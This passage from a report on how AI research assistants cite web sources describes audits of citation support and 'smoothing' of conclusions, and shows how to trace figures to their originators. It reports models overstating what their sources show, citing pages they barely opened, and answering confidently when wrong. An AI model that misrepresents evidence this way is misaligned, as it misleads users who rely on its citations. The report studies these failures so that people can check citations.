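| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation gave the dose and the purpose but not the starting week. In this study, evidence missing from a quotation was usually elsewhere in the guidelines. The conditions were favourable, however, because the researchers wrote the questions from the guidelines and gave the models the relevant sections.

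### Giving the verdict

A claim is *supported* if the page establishes every point in it, *partly supported* if the page establishes only some of them, *absent* if the page establishes none, and *contradicted* if the page conflicts with the claim.

Suppose the link in the library example opens the library's annual report, which contains this passage: "We ended overdue fines in July 2021. Over the next year, as our branches reopened after the pandemic, returns of long-overdue books rose by 30%."

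| Claim | What the annual report contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The library abolished fines in 2021 | The same fact, with the month | Supported |
| Abolishing fines raised the number of books returned by 30% | A 30% rise, for long-overdue books only, while branches were reopening | Partly supported |
| Most libraries in the state have followed | Nothing about other libraries | Absent |

If the report had stated that only 9 of the state's 140 library systems had ended fines, it would have contradicted the third claim. A single yes-or-no score would mark the whole sentence as unsupported. The three verdicts are more useful because they show that the writer can repair the sentence by keeping the first claim, narrowing the second, and either finding another source for the third or deleting it.

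Most mistakes are cases of partial support, which are easy to miss because the cited page looks right. Zhang and colleagues sort these cases into four types. An *unsupported addition* is a detail that the evidence lacks, such as the starting week for aspirin. *Strength inflation* turns "should" into "must", *scope inflation* extends a finding to people or things it did not cover, and a *causal upgrade* presents an association as a cause. The second library claim contains both scope inflation and a causal upgrade. Of the 401 cases in Claude Opus 5's answers, 347 were unsupported additions, 40 were strength inflation, 9 were scope inflation and 5 were causal upgrades.

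Contradictions are much rarer. Zhang and colleagues found only two across all 14 models. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes another from an earlier system, GPT-4 with web search, which stated that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all groups. According to the page it cited, the evidence did not support equal impact. The same system recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction, but cited a source that discussed only biphasic devices, which send it both ways. That source doesn't contain the recommendation, though a search for "defibrillator" would have found plenty of matching text.

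A claim about a combination needs evidence on the combination itself, so sources that each cover only one part are not enough. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) gives the example of a report on three techniques for making AI models cheaper to run. The report concluded that using all three would keep very large models fast. Its sources showed that each technique could cut costs in particular settings, but none had tested them together.

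### Pages on the right subject that do not support the claim

Onweller and colleagues, who work at the accounting firm PwC, ran the test on a large scale. They gave 14 models a web search tool and 130 research questions from two existing test sets, and had each model write reports with links in the text. A parser, which is software that follows fixed rules and needs no language model, then took the reports apart. It found the citations in whatever format the model had used, merged repeated addresses, split the text into sentences, and assigned citations by backward attribution. Other software fetched the cited pages. Each pair of sentence and page then got three scores of 0 or 1:

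- *Link Works* is 1 if the page opens. A missing page, a refusal or a timeout scores 0.
- *Relevant Content* is 1 if a model judge, reading the first 5,000 characters of the page, finds that it is on the same topic as the claim.
- *Fact Check* is 1 if the judge finds that the page supports the facts, numbers and dates in the claim or is consistent with them. It is 0 if the page contradicts them or does not mention them, or if the judge is uncertain.

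The table gives the average scores, along with the share of questions for which the model produced a report with valid citations:

| Model | Cited report produced | Link Works | Relevant Content | Fact Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
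| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
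| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, links opened at least 94% of the time and led to a page on the right topic at least 80% of the time, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. So a reader who checks only that a link opens to a page on the right topic learns little about whether the page supports the claim. Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored more than 20 points below Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2.

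A score of 0 covers claims the page contradicts, claims missing from the page and claims that left the judge unsure, and a long sentence can get it for one missing detail, so the results don't show that half of what these models wrote was false. Two features of the method probably add failures that a careful reader would not count. Backward attribution matches some sentences to the wrong page, as in the example with pages A and B. The software also scores every page separately, so if two sources each support half of a sentence, both can fail. Truncation may also add failures. Onweller and colleagues state no length limit for Fact Check, but if the judge saw only the beginning of each page, as it did for relevance, it would have missed evidence further down. On the other hand, accepting claims that are merely "consistent" with the page makes the test more lenient than this report's definition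 of support.

The researchers checked the judge only lightly. They reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand and adjusted it, but they give no error rate that could be used to correct the scores. The number of scored reports is also unclear. Every figure in the table's second column is a multiple of 1/30, and some, such as 83.3%, are impossible with 130 questions, so the scores may rest on about 30 questions per model. The gap between relevance and support is far too wide for these problems to explain, but a difference of a few points between two models means little.

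### What happens when an agent searches more

Onweller and colleagues also varied how much two of the models could search, from a maximum of 2 tool calls (actions such as a web search) to 150. The share of supported claims fell for both:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
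| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues report an average fall of about 42%, meaning percentage points. They attribute the fall to information overload, in which a model more easily mixes up which information came from which page as it gathers more pages.

GPT-5.4's fall is too large to be chance, but it doesn't fit steady overload very well, because most of it came between 2 and 10 calls and between 100 and 150, with a drop of only about nine points between 10 and 100. The evidence for Claude Opus 4.6 is weaker than it looks. The researchers do not give the number of citations at each setting, but the published percentages at 70 calls fit a sample of 47, which would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Reports based on more searching may also contain more claims, and more specific ones, which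 are harder to support. A report with 58 supported claims out of 100 can still be more useful than one with 8 out of 10, as long as someone checks it.

The experiment tested only two models, so it cannot show that all agents get worse as they search more. Vendors have since released newer models, and anyone who relies on a particular assistant should look for results on the version they use.

Some later results suggest a different explanation, that agents cite pages they have hardly read. Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini research agent. On one set of questions, Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited, and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, Luna relied on search extracts with a median length of 585 characters, which may well leave out a study's limitations.

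Their study measures what they call *smoothing*, a subtler fault than missing support, in which a report's conclusion has some support in its sources but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows. For each conclusion, one model collects supporting passages from all the documents the report cites, and another looks for passages that limit or contradict it. A judge then scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. Depending on the question set, 25% to 27% of Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with 45% to 54% for Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for the Gemini agent. These shares may be too high, since a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's flags.

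Within any one system, reports that cited more documents were hardly more prone to smoothing, which suggests that overload is not the main cause. When the researchers gave the models the full text of the cited documents and told them to match their conclusions to the evidence, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. The share fell much less when the models received only the documents or only the instructions. A user can do the same by giving the assistant the cited documents and asking it to revise its conclusions to match the evidence.

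Models can also overstate how closely a paper matches a question, even when they are given the paper. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), six AI systems made 38 claims that a supplied paper was a near match for a new research question, and independent checks rejected 26 of them. The systems' own checks caught 21 of the 26 errors but also rejected 3 of the 12 correct claims. The sample is small, but it suggests that asking an assistant to recheck its citations is a useful first pass, as long as a person reviews what it rejects.

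### SourceCheckup and the doctors

Liu and colleagues used human judges for their 2023 audit of search products. Checking tens of thousands of citations that way would be very expensive, so later audits rely on model judges, and their results depend on how good the judge is. SourceCheckup, the medical precedent for such audits, put more work into testing its judge. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used SourceCheckup to check seven models on 800 medical questions, with 58,000 pairs of statements and sources.

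SourceCheckup generates questions, collects each model's answers and sources, splits the answers into statements, and checks every statement against the sources. According to Stanford HAI's account of an earlier version, the questions came from Mayo Clinic pages for patients, from UpToDate, a reference work for doctors, and from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. A statement passed if any source in the answer supported it. This avoids having to match links to claims, but a statement can pass even when the source that supports it is cited for a different claim.

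In the published study, between 50% and 90% of answers, depending on the model, lacked full support. GPT-4o with web search was among the best, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported. These figures suggest that unsupported statements cluster in the same answers. If each statement independently had a 30% chance of being unsupported, only about a third of answers with three statements would be fully supported, and even fewer longer answers would be, but more than half of all its answers were. One unsupported statement is therefore a good reason to check the rest of that answer closely.

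To test the judge, doctors reviewed hundreds of statements and sources. In the earlier version, GPT-4's verdicts agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another. That is good evidence for using a model judge, though the comparison somewhat overstates its accuracy, because a consensus removes individual doctors' mistakes and is easier to agree with. The earlier version also found that support was worst for the questions from Reddit, which came from the people least able to spot an error. GPT-4 with web search gave fully supported answers to only 30% of them.

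### When the page supports a claim that is wrong

A page can support a claim that is false. Huang and colleagues object that citation audits treat support from one text as support from the scientific consensus, even though the text may be outdated or disputed, or the assistant may have picked it because it fits the claim. For example, an assistant could accurately cite a ten-year-old treatment guideline and still recommend a dose that doctors have since abandoned. Huang and colleagues would instead check each claim against the wider literature, so that claims without citations can be checked too.

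A claim can also be true when the cited page doesn't support it. Jeong, for example, found a roughly correct vaccine efficacy figure attached to an eye study. Supported claims do tend to be more accurate, but the correlation is loose. When Amani and colleagues rated the factuality of ChatGPT's claims on a scale up to 5, claims supported by their own citations averaged 3.47, and claims that no page supported averaged 2.84.

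Checking whether a claim is true is much harder than checking whether the cited page supports it. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists to judge claims from reports in their own fields, and hid test claims with known answers among them. Most of the test claims contained a planted error. Working without help, the specialists got 60.8% of the test claims right. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which they reviewed evidence and arguments from AI fact-checkers. The question of support is narrower, and people answer it more consistently. Zhang and colleagues' two annotators, for instance, agreed closely on whether quotations supported claims. The objection is sound, but it is a reason to add a check for truth while keeping the check for support, which takes less work and catches many errors.

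The second check is whether the source itself is adequate. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, this depends on how the reader intends to use the source and on its study design, date, population and institutional authority. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2026) score source credibility separately from whether the answer follows the sources. Using 100 claims on topics prone to misinformation, they found that Perplexity cited the most credible sources, while GPT-4o cited non-credible ones more often on sensitive topics. For an important claim, the checker should look at the page's date, check for a newer edition, and search for a reputable source that disagrees.

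## Recognising a page that repeats someone else's finding

A source's adequacy also depends on whether its publisher made the finding or copied it from someone else. A page that repeats a finding, like the blog post on remote work, can support the claim it is cited for and still repeat someone else's mistake.

A page can be the original source for one claim and repeat someone else's finding for another. A newspaper article based on the paper's own interview with a minister is the original source for the interview, but not for the unemployment rate it also quotes. For each claim, the checker should ask who did the counting, measuring, interviewing or deciding, and whether that person or body published the page.

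### Six kinds of relay page

| Kind of page | What its publisher does | How the originator's credit gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Syndicated copy | Republishes an article from another outlet or a news agency | The web address and logo belong to the republisher, and the original credit shrinks to a few words in the byline |
| Rewritten news story | Retells a study, a report or another outlet's reporting | The credit becomes "researchers" or "a report", often without a link |
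| Statistics round-up | Collects dozens of figures on one subject | The figures come from other round-ups, and the names of the surveys drop out on the way |
| Commercial database | Compiles other bodies' figures and sells access | Later writers credit the database, whose own source note may sit behind a paywall |
| Encyclopedia article | Summarises published sources | The article has footnotes, but the AI answer cites only the article |
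| Machine-written page | Publishes text from a language model | The model may have had no source, or may attach a real name to an invented finding |

AI answers sometimes credit a news story to an outlet that republished it instead of the agency that supplied it. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025), a guide from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), calls this "incorrect attribution of secondary/syndicated content". In its example, an evaluator asked Perplexity how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, and the answer used the phrase "According to RTBF". RTBF, a Belgian public broadcaster, had taken the articles almost entirely from news agencies and credited them in joint bylines such as "with AFP", but the answer omitted that credit. AFP may not be the original source of a death toll either, since agencies usually get such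 figures from officials or rescue services.

AI assistants also rewrite news, and they often don't name the source in their text even when they link to it. In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) tested how AI models with web search use Canadian journalism. 52% of answers linked to at least one Canadian site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. When the models were asked directly to name the outlet, the rate rose to between 74% and 97%. Asking an assistant which outlet reported a story is therefore worthwhile, although it may name one that republished the story.

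### How "121 emails a day" lost its source

Hostinger's *How many emails are sent per day?* (2026) is a typical statistics round-up from a web-hosting company. Its "Top 10 email statistics for 2026" include the figure that the average office worker receives 121 business emails a day and sends around 40. Hostinger names no source for this, although it credits many other figures on the page to Statista, a commercial database, or to other companies' round-ups.

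Other pages give the same number and disagree about where it came from:

- Clean Email (2026) credits cloudHQ, a software company whose 2025 blog post states that workers "now" receive 121 emails.
- Mailbird's *2025 Survey* (2025) credits Statista.
- Stealth Agents' *AI Email Management Statistics 2026* (2026) credits Adobe, on a page marked as verified in June 2026.
- alfred_ (2026) credits the Radicati Group, a market research firm, and dates the figure to 2024.
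- Prosperity Media's *How Many Emails Are Sent Per Day In 2026?* (2026) introduces the office-worker figures with "Statistics show".
- Fixwires' *Fascinating Email Facts and Statistics* credits another compiler, DMR, and dates the figure to 2015.

The figure traces back to Radicati, but to 2014 rather than 2024. In April 2014 the Radicati Group announced its *Email Statistics Report, 2014-2018*. That November, an article in CIO magazine, excerpted on Radicati's website, credited the firm with finding that people receive *and send* an average of 121 business messages a day. The article added that Radicati expected the average to reach 140 by 2018.

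The number in the 2026 round-ups is therefore about twelve years old, and its meaning has probably changed. If CIO reported it correctly, 121 was the total of emails sent and received, but the round-ups present it as the number received and add 40 sent emails. CIO was also repeating the figure secondhand, so confirming this requires checking the 2014 report. Of the pages listed, alfred_ correctly names Radicati but gives the wrong year, and Fixwires gives the wrong name and a year that is only close.

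The figure of 121 emails a day may still be roughly right. Clean Email also cites 117 a day from Microsoft's 2025 *Work Trend Index*, which is the place to start for anyone who needs a current number. But the compilers don't seem to check the figures they copy. Mailbird says 121 a day closely matches its own survey, yet roughly 60% of respondents in that survey reported receiving 200 business emails or fewer *a week*, and 121 a day would be about 600 in five days.

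A second figure shows how a database can be credited with someone else's forecast. Fixwires credits Radicati with a forecast that the world would send and receive more than 347 billion emails a day by the end of 2023. alfred_ gives 347.3 billion as the number of emails people send and receive, and credits the database Statista ("Statista, 2024"). This is very probably the same forecast, presented as an actual count.

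Hostinger also reports a finding of its own on the same page. It analysed a billion emails that passed through its platform in January 2026 and found that 43.9% reached an inbox. It explains what data it used, so a reader can judge the result. However, the top-ten list presents this figure as the share of "all emails sent globally", which one company's traffic cannot establish. The list also doesn't show that Hostinger measured this figure itself but copied another from an unnamed source.

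Round-ups like these have a commercial purpose. Hostinger describes the page's author as a specialist in link building, which means getting other websites to link to one's own. A page of short, quotable figures attracts links from writers who need a number, and those links can move the page up in search results. A higher ranking may also help an AI assistant's search find the page.

### Signs that a page is a relay

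The email pages show most of the signs that a checker can look for:

- The research has no name. "A study found" and "statistics show" give the reader nothing to search for, and a writer who had read the study could have given its title.
- The credit leads to another relay. Clean Email's reference to cloudHQ looks like proper sourcing until the reader opens it and finds a company blog.
- A chart has no source note. A careful relay includes one: Our World in Data, a site that explains research on global problems, states beneath a chart on anaemia that the data come from the World Health Organization via the World Bank, and gives the year.
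- There is no method. An originator can normally tell readers how many people it asked, when it asked them and what the question was.
- An old figure has a new date. The year in a title, or a "verified" label, usually shows when someone edited the page, which may be years after anyone collected the data.
- The byline contains another organisation's name, such as a news agency.
- A search for the number turns up the same digits with several different credits.

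None of these signs is conclusive. The people who produced a figure sometimes publish it in a press release without explaining their method, and a government statistics office may explain its method in a separate document. But a page with two or three of the signs is unlikely to be the original source of the figure.

### The Tow Center test

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University, tested whether AI search tools could trace a news excerpt to its publisher. According to CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025, the researchers took excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 news publishers. They gave every excerpt to eight tools and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three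 results.

The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the queries. The rate ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers and never declined to answer.

Some tools identified the right article but linked to a copy of it on Yahoo News or AOL. Licensing deals did not prevent this. The Texas Tribune had a partnership with Perplexity, yet Perplexity Pro cited syndicated versions for three of the ten Tribune excerpts, and the free version cited an unofficial copy for one. A deal also did not guarantee that a tool would find the article. The San Francisco Chronicle's owner had an agreement with OpenAI, and the paper allowed OpenAI's crawler, the program that collects pages for the search tool. ChatGPT still identified only one of the ten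 Chronicle excerpts, and it did not link to the article. However, *Time*, which had deals with both companies, was among the publishers the tools identified most accurately.

Blocking a crawler can make an AI assistant more likely to cite a republished copy of an article instead of the original. USA Today blocked ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT cited a USA Today article through Yahoo News, which had republished it. A publisher's block applies only to its own site, so the crawler may still reach copies on other sites.

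The 60% figure covers wrong articles, wrong publishers and wrong addresses of every kind, and CJR gives no separate total for citations of copies. The researchers ran each query only once, in February 2025, and the tools have changed a great deal since. Users rarely paste in an excerpt and ask who published it, but an assistant has to be able to answer that question to replace a republished article with the original.

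Other evidence suggests that AI assistants rarely cite one kind of copy, the syndicated press release. Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Barely Cites Syndicated News Or Press Releases* describes a BuzzStream report on 4 million AI citations, in which press releases sent out through syndication services hardly appeared. Editorial content and companies' own newsrooms were cited more often. BuzzStream sells software for media outreach, so it benefits if companies believe that press coverage matters. Its result concerns press releases more than copies of news articles on sites such as Yahoo News, so it does not contradict the Tow Center's examples.

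### Which kinds of site assistants cite

Several studies have sorted the pages that AI systems cite by type of website, which doesn't necessarily show how often those pages repeat someone else's finding. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (Zhen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers 160,860 citations from the answers of Doubao, DeepSeek, Tencent Yuanbao and Qwen to 614 questions. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compares Google's AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash with ordinary Google search, using 11,500 queries from December 2025. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with 11,000 factual queries and includes OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with web search. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) covers the answers of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to 712 questions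 on politics, health and the environment.

| Study | Government sites | Other kinds of site |
|---|---|---|
| Zhen and colleagues | 4.5% of citations | News media 28.8%, industry portals 24.1%, company sites 12.9% |
| Grossman and colleagues | Less likely to appear than in ordinary search | Educational institutions also less likely, Google's own sites more likely |
| Huang, Goyal and colleagues | About 7% to 9%, including other institutions, much as in ordinary search | GPT-4o mini cited Wikipedia for 49% of queries |
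| Allaham and Diakopoulos | 33% of citations to the 25 most cited sites | Wikipedia 15% of the same citations |

The 33% differs so much from the other figures mostly because it is a share of citations to the 25 most cited sites, not of all citations. Those 25 sites received only 23.8% of all citations, so the government sites among them received about 8% of the total. Government sites outside the top 25 would add something to that.

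Some of the remaining differences come from the questions asked. Zhen and colleagues chose their questions to study how brands appear in answers, and a question about hotels gives an assistant little reason to cite a government site. In their data, government sites received 14.7% of citations on law and 8.2% on healthcare, but only 1% to 4% in most consumer fields.

Grossman and colleagues found that Google's AI Overviews use fewer government sources than ordinary search, but Huang, Goyal and colleagues did not. Grossman and colleagues compared the two systems query by query and adjusted for each site's popularity and whether it blocked Google's AI crawler. Huang, Goyal and colleagues compared overall shares, which could easily hide a small difference, and they counted other institutions together with government. The first method is better suited to detecting a difference, but the second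 result suggests that the difference is not large, at least for factual questions.

Grossman and colleagues also found a likely cause of relay citations. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers that the other two systems cited regularly, including Reuters, the BBC, *Nature* and the journal platform ScienceDirect. All 21 block the crawler Google uses for Gemini. When one of them originates a finding, Gemini can reach it only through someone else's page.

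#### Why the type of site is a weak guide

The host of a page is often not its author. In the count by Allaham and Diakopoulos, "government" includes PubMed Central and PubMed. The US government runs both, but the articles and abstracts on them are by researchers around the world. The two sites account for 47% of the government citations among the top 25. Without them, the government share falls from 33% to about 18%.

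A reader can also mistake an original source for a page that repeats one. Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, found that AI answers about US politics often cited the American Presidency Project, an archive at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They classed it as academia, but it holds presidents' speeches and other official documents. For a claim about what a president said, the archive provides the original text, even though it is on a university's website.

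The right source also depends on the question. One query used by Zhen and colleagues asks for a projector maker's official after-sales telephone number. The maker's own site is the original source for that number, and a government page or a respected newspaper could only repeat it. A newspaper is the original source for its own investigation, while a health ministry's page on a disease may take all its figures from elsewhere. The share of an assistant's citations that go to government pages therefore doesn't show whether it relies on pages that repeat other sources.

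Mochizuki and colleagues came closer to measuring citations of pages that repeat another source, because they defined the primary source separately for each question. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash about the policies and ideology of nine Japanese and five US parties, for example whether a party puts limiting debt ahead of investment for growth, and counted only that party's website as primary. They asked each model all 280 questions five times, which gave 4,200 answers in September 2025.

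| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations to the party's own site, Japan | 63.0% | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Citations to the party's own site, US | 43.9% | 27.0% | 28.1% |

For US parties, between 56% and 73% of citations therefore led to pages outside the parties' own sites. Some of those pages did not repeat another source, since speeches in the Santa Barbara archive count as secondary here. Even so, the same three models cited party sites much more often for Japan. This difference may depend largely on how fully parties explain their policies online and how much other people write about them. Questions about the largest parties, which attract the most commentary, tended to produce fewer citations to the parties' own sites.

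None of these studies traced individual claims back to their original sources, so the share of AI citations that lead to pages repeating someone else's finding is still unknown. To measure it, researchers would have to trace a sample of claims by hand, as in the email example, which takes much longer than sorting web addresses.

### Pages that AI wrote

If a language model wrote a page, any factual finding on it either came from someone else or has no original source, because the model has not surveyed anyone, attended a trial or measured a river.

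Allaham and Diakopoulos estimated how often AI search tools cite such pages. Their software extracted the text of 19,154 of the 26,266 pages that the four tools had cited. They ran this text through Pangram, a program that classifies writing as human or AI-generated, and it labelled 3,056 pages, or 16%, as likely or highly likely to be AI-generated. Copilot had the highest rate at 27.8%, followed by Gemini at 14.7%, Perplexity at 9.4% and ChatGPT at 7.3%. ChatGPT's rate is understated relative to the others because it is a share of all the pages ChatGPT cited, including those whose text the software could not extract.

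The overall figure depends on the detector. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human texts from before 2022 or on 200 texts that the researchers newly generated. But it missed about 31% of 105 recent articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated, assuming that AI wrote all of them. The researchers therefore treat 16% as a lower bound.

The figure may also include pages that are not relays. A detector classifies text by its wording, and a scientist who has a model polish an article is still the originator of its results. Pangram flagged 44 of 1,078 pages on PubMed Central, and some of those may be such articles. The researchers searched 200 flagged pages for a statement that the publisher had used AI and found none, so they could not confirm the labels that way.

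Pangram flagged every page it examined from iere.org (62 pages), biologyinsights.com (41) and factually.co (28), which describes itself as an AI-powered research tool. If one page on such a site looks machine-written, the checker can reasonably distrust the others. But a list of bad sites would not solve the problem, because Pangram flagged pages on 1,754 sites, and two thirds of them had only one flagged page.

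Sometimes an AI tool cites another of its own answers. Yezza and colleagues describe an answer in which Gemini supported a statement about Greenland with a link to a shared Gemini conversation.

Machine-written pages can also give a false credit, which is harder to notice than a missing one. CJR's *When the Pink-Slime Researchers Become the Pink Slime* (2025) describes an AI agent that the Tow Center set up in October 2025 to look for mentions of its work in the news. The agent soon found unfamiliar sites with made-up quotes from the centre's director, Emily Bell, on the launch of Grokipedia, Elon Musk's AI-generated encyclopedia. One site, Berawang News, gave her a doctorate she does not have and published the article under the name of a real journalist with no connection to the site. Another, supposedly that of a Canadian technology company, attributed statistics to Tow Center reports that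 do not exist.

These pages would pass several of the tests for a relay, since they name an expert, an institution and an author. The checker can expose them only by searching the institution's own site for the quotation or report, or by asking the institution. CJR had no reason to think that many people visit the sites. An AI search tool may still find them, because such tools tend to draw more on less popular sites. Grossman and colleagues found that the first source came from one of the thousand most popular sites for 52.7% of queries in ordinary Google search, but for only 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini.

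### When a relay page is the right source

Requiring an assistant to always cite the original source would make some answers worse, because readers cannot access many originals. Yezza and colleagues criticise ChatGPT for citing Statista on China's exports, because readers without a subscription cannot easily check the numbers. Statista is repeating someone else's data in such a case, but the same objection applies to an original study behind a paywall. They also object to sources that are not in the same language as the answer. If the original is a report in Japanese, a careful English news story may be the only version that most readers of an English answer can check.

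A page that repeats someone else's finding can also explain what the original leaves unclear. Our World in Data explains alongside its anaemia chart what anaemia is, what causes it and why it matters in childhood and pregnancy, which a table from the World Health Organization would not do. That page is more useful to someone who wants to understand the subject, and its source note leads to the data.

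The most important reason to cite someone other than the originator is that originators often have an interest in the matter. When asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini cited two pages from the Kremlin and one from the Russian embassy in Ireland. An evaluator noted that the answer left out the constitutional changes that had allowed him to stay. On another question, half of Gemini's sources about the chipmaker Nvidia came from Nvidia, and the answer read like a press release. Both the Kremlin and Nvidia originate much of what they publish about themselves, but that doesn't make them reliable judges of it. Mochizuki and colleagues would like to see more citations of parties' own sites on questions about party policy, but they want independent sources cited as well when there are doubts about a primary source or when the question concerns the quality of a product.

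Independent criticism usually contributes findings or analysis of its own. A reviewer who tests a graphics card is the original source of the test results, and a historian who analyses a constitutional change is the original source of that analysis. If a claim comes from an interested party, that is therefore a good reason not to cite that party alone, but a much weaker reason to cite a page that only repeats what the party said.

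Which page an answer should cite depends on what the sentence claims. If it reports a number, a quotation or a research result, the citation should lead to the original source whenever the reader can open it. If the original is closed or in another language, the answer should name it and link to a page that repeats the claim and also names the source, for example as "World Health Organization data, via Our World in Data". If the sentence reports an explanation, a comparison or a criticism, the right source is the page that contains it. A round-up that gives a number without naming its source meets none of these conditions, so a checker who finds one cited has to keep looking for the original.

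## Following a claim back to its originator

A checker who wants the original has to work backwards from the cited page and ask at each step where its publisher got the claim:

1. Pick out the most distinctive part of the claim. An odd figure such as 347.3 billion is easier to trace than 50%, and an unusual phrase is easier than a common one.
2. Read the page for the name of any survey, agency, company or researcher. The name may be in the text, under a chart, in the byline or in a footnote.
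3. Open what the page names, and find the claim there.
4. If that source credits someone else, go back to step 2.
5. Stop at whoever collected, calculated or first stated the thing. That person or body credits nobody else for it and can normally explain how they got it.

If a page doesn't credit a claim to anyone, the checker can search for the claim's distinctive wording in quotation marks, plus a word for the subject, and look for an older page that credits someone.

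It helps to write down each page's publisher, date, exact wording and credited source. In the remote-work example, the checker could then compare the association's "small firms that have office staff" with the reporter's "small firms" and see where the condition disappeared.

Some claims have more than one possible stopping point. If a think tank divides a government's health spending by the population, the think tank originated the per-person figure and the government originated the total. If a charity pays a polling company to run a survey, a full report from either is a good place to stop.

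A checker who follows a Wikipedia footnote will sometimes find that the source does not support the claim. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, a 2025 study of 1,500 articles about people, found that the publicly accessible sources cited in the articles did not support a sizable fraction of the claims.

### Putting the pages in order

A page cannot be the source of an older page, so dates rule out many possible sources. A copy in a web archive is more reliable evidence than the date on the page, because it shows that the claim was there by the day the copy was saved, though the claim may have appeared earlier. Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles, so a checker can find the edit that introduced a claim.

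Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than which page is older. If two pages give the same wrong year or misspell a name in the same way, one probably copied the other, or both copied a third, so the older page is not necessarily the source.

The Casio F-91W, a cheap digital watch, shows why it matters which source made a claim first. In March 2009, its Wikipedia article began to give the release year as 1991. A BBC article repeated that year in 2011, and its writer probably took it from Wikipedia. Primary sources repeatedly told people who contacted them that the year was 1989, but the BBC article made the error hard to remove because Wikipedia's editors usually treat the BBC as reliable. The error stayed until 2019, when KSNV, an American television station, published an article about it. An editor then restored 1989 and cited KSNV.

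This is circular reporting, in which information seems to come from several independent sources but really comes from one. The cartoonist Randall Munroe coined the word "citogenesis" for circular reporting that involves Wikipedia. The two pages seem to confirm each other until the checker looks at the dates, which show that the claim went from Wikipedia in 2009 to the BBC in 2011 and then back to Wikipedia. The claim therefore started with a Wikipedia editor, who cannot be the originator of a watch's release date.

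Casio released the F-91W, so it is the original source for the launch date. Its current product page, *F-91W watches*, gives the year as 1989, and the trace can stop there for the year. Wikipedia now gives the month as June, but tracing that would take another document from Casio. A catalogue from the time would be stronger evidence for both, since companies can misremember their own history.

### Dead ends, and how to cite them

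Some searches never reach the originator. The right citation then depends on where the trail ended:

| Where the trail ends | What to try next | How to cite it |
|---|---|---|
| The originator's own report | Compare it with the claim | Cite the originator |
| A page that names no source | Search for older pages with the same wording | State that the page gives no source, or drop the claim |
| A circle of pages that rely on one another | Date the pages and look for a source outside the circle | Cite none of them as evidence for the claim |
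| A lost report, with no archived copy | Ask the publisher or a library | Name the originator, "as reported by" the page that the checker read |
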